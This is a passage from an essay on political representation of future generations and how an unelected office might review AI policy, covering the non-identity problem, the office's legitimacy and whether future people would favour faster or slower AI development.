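Future people cannot vote a representative in or out, and Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, asks how anyone could represent people who do not exist yet. Ekeli admits that his own proposal cannot solve this problem. Read replies that posterity will judge the Guardians, but a bad reputation after their deaths will not restrain them. A better answer is that the reviewer's authority comes from today's parliament, which creates the office, sets its limits and can abolish it,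 so a reviewer should not claim a mandate from the future. Auditors and judges work on the same basis.

Not knowing what future people will want is less of a problem if the office concentrates on needs such as clean water. Read limits his Guardians to "basic needs" and "fundamental interests". But this focus gives less guidance about AI, because people who agree on those needs still disagree about whether faster or slower development would meet them.

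The third premise rests on what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large data centre brings some people to a town and keeps others away, which changes who meets whom and when they have children. After several generations, most of the town's residents may be people who would not otherwise have been born. Suppose the data centre has polluted their water, but their lives are still worth living. They cannot say it made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

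This is a serious problem for anyone who believes that an action is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. A reviewer can instead judge that a town with clean water is a better result than a town with polluted water, even if different people would live in each. Some philosophers reject such comparisons, but the same puzzle arises when an elected parliament passes a climate law, so it gives no special reason to distrust an unelected office.

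The puzzle does affect how the law should describe the job. In Read's draft oath, the Guardians promise that nothing the UK does "hurts them or prevents them from being". Almost every large policy prevents some possible people from being born, so no Guardian could keep that promise literally. The law should also mention human extinction separately, because extinction would leave no future people whose interests the reviewer could defend.

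The most practical part of the objection is the danger that reviewers would favor one ideology. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, who would be elected by members of environmental groups. Ekeli objects that those members would have two votes while everyone else had one, and that a single movement would decide what future people need. Read chose a lottery partly to avoid this, and says that no one can assume the Guardians would take a "green" line. But their training would include field visits to ecosystems that need protection, and none to hospitals or laboratories. Whoever designs the training or writes the briefings could influence the Guardians more than the lottery does.

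Entrenchment can also harm the people it is meant to help. González-Ricoy warns in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* that a constitution can impose the founding generation's will on later ones. An AI rule from 2026 could do the same if later parliaments found it very hard to change. An ordinary law that must be renewed regularly carries less of this risk, but a hostile government can repeal it more easily.

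### Oversight, participation and the final decision

The political scientist Graham Smith argues that unelected bodies can be democratic too. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), he argues that democracies have always needed people to watch those in power. Ancient Athens had overseers and auditors, some of whom it chose by lot. An office whose members don't stand for election could likewise watch for the short-termism that elections encourage.

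Smith does not think expertise gives such an office enough legitimacy. He wants citizens to help assess possible futures, judge petitions and perhaps take part in running the office. Long-term decisions involve values as well as facts, and a varied group may notice the many different interests of future people more readily than a few specialists would. Public involvement would also make the office answerable to the public as well as to the politicians who appoint it. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 77% of the Senedd members who answered a survey were open to working with citizens' panels.

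Open consultations tend to attract people who already care about the subject, so Smith prefers to select participants at random for some tasks. Because everyone on a panel is alive today, a panel can make an office more accountable to present citizens, but it cannot give future people control over it.

The simplest reply is that review without a veto leaves the decision with elected people. Under the illustrative right, the reviewer could not stop the sales-tax exemption. A published opinion still has influence, as Levin complained, and a 30-day delay could kill a bill in the last month of a parliamentary session. These effects are a reason to let elected members control the delay and to rule it out in the final weeks of a session, but a much weaker reason to forbid the opinion. The objection succeeds against 12 unelected Guardians with a permanent veto, but not against an official whose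 advice parliament can reject.

### Would future people want faster or slower AI?

If faster AI development brought forward a cure for a common cancer from 2045 to 2040, it would save many people, including some who are not yet born. AI might also make later generations much richer, or help them prevent a pandemic. An office that always favoured delay would ignore these people's interests.

Slower development might spare future people a lasting harm. Developers could lose control of a powerful system, or a small group could use one to hold power indefinitely. Researchers would have more time to test systems, and governments would have more time to write better rules.

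The more weight a reviewer gives to distant generations, the stronger the case for caution. Someone born in 2150 would gain little from a cure that arrived in 2040 instead of 2045, because doctors would have had it for a century either way. But a permanent loss of freedom would affect that person and everyone born later.

The argument for delay works only if delay makes a lasting harm less likely. If a careful country slowed down, a less careful one might take the lead, and the world would wait longer for AI's help against other dangers. But delay could lower the risk if researchers used the time well. People who care equally about the future can therefore disagree about delay because they predict different effects.

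Ekeli discusses a similar dispute over nuclear power, in which a majority wants new reactors to limit climate change and a minority fears what they will leave behind. He would give the minority time to make its case, then let parliament or the voters decide. Anderson found that in long-term debates, the division between those who are hopeful about technology and those who fear ecological decline often matters more than party. He adds that institutions for the future that depend on cross-party consensus may have to avoid many of the most important questions. The pace of AI development could easily become one of those questions.

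### How a reviewer should report disagreement

An advocate can reasonably take a side, as Walker did when he called for a pause on AI data centres. A reviewer who sees confidential papers and can ask for a delay has more reason to set out the opposing case fairly. Otherwise a minister who wants faster development will treat the office as an opponent and share as little as possible.

The opinion should estimate how much the measure would change the pace of AI before discussing whether that change is good. For many tax reliefs, the effect will be too small to justify a long argument about catastrophe, so the reviewer can spend more time on cost, electricity and control of the computing power.

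For a measure that could make a large difference, such as a national programme to build frontier AI, the reviewer should present the best cases for going faster and for going slower, with the assumptions behind each. Averaging the two into a moderate forecast would hide the disagreement. It would be more useful to say what evidence should change a reader's mind, such as the results of particular safety tests. If the reviewer's own experts disagree, the opinion could include a signed dissent, as court judgments do. A citizens' panel could report which risks its members would accept but could not settle how likely those risks are.

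Some recommendations make sense on either view. A vote to renew a tax relief after five years lets parliament extend it if AI proves safe and valuable, and end it if not. A contract the government can leave has a similar advantage. The reviewer should look for such options first, but should not pretend every dispute has one. When the evidence clearly favours one side, the reviewer should say so in the opinion and explain why, even if ministers or campaigners dislike the answer.
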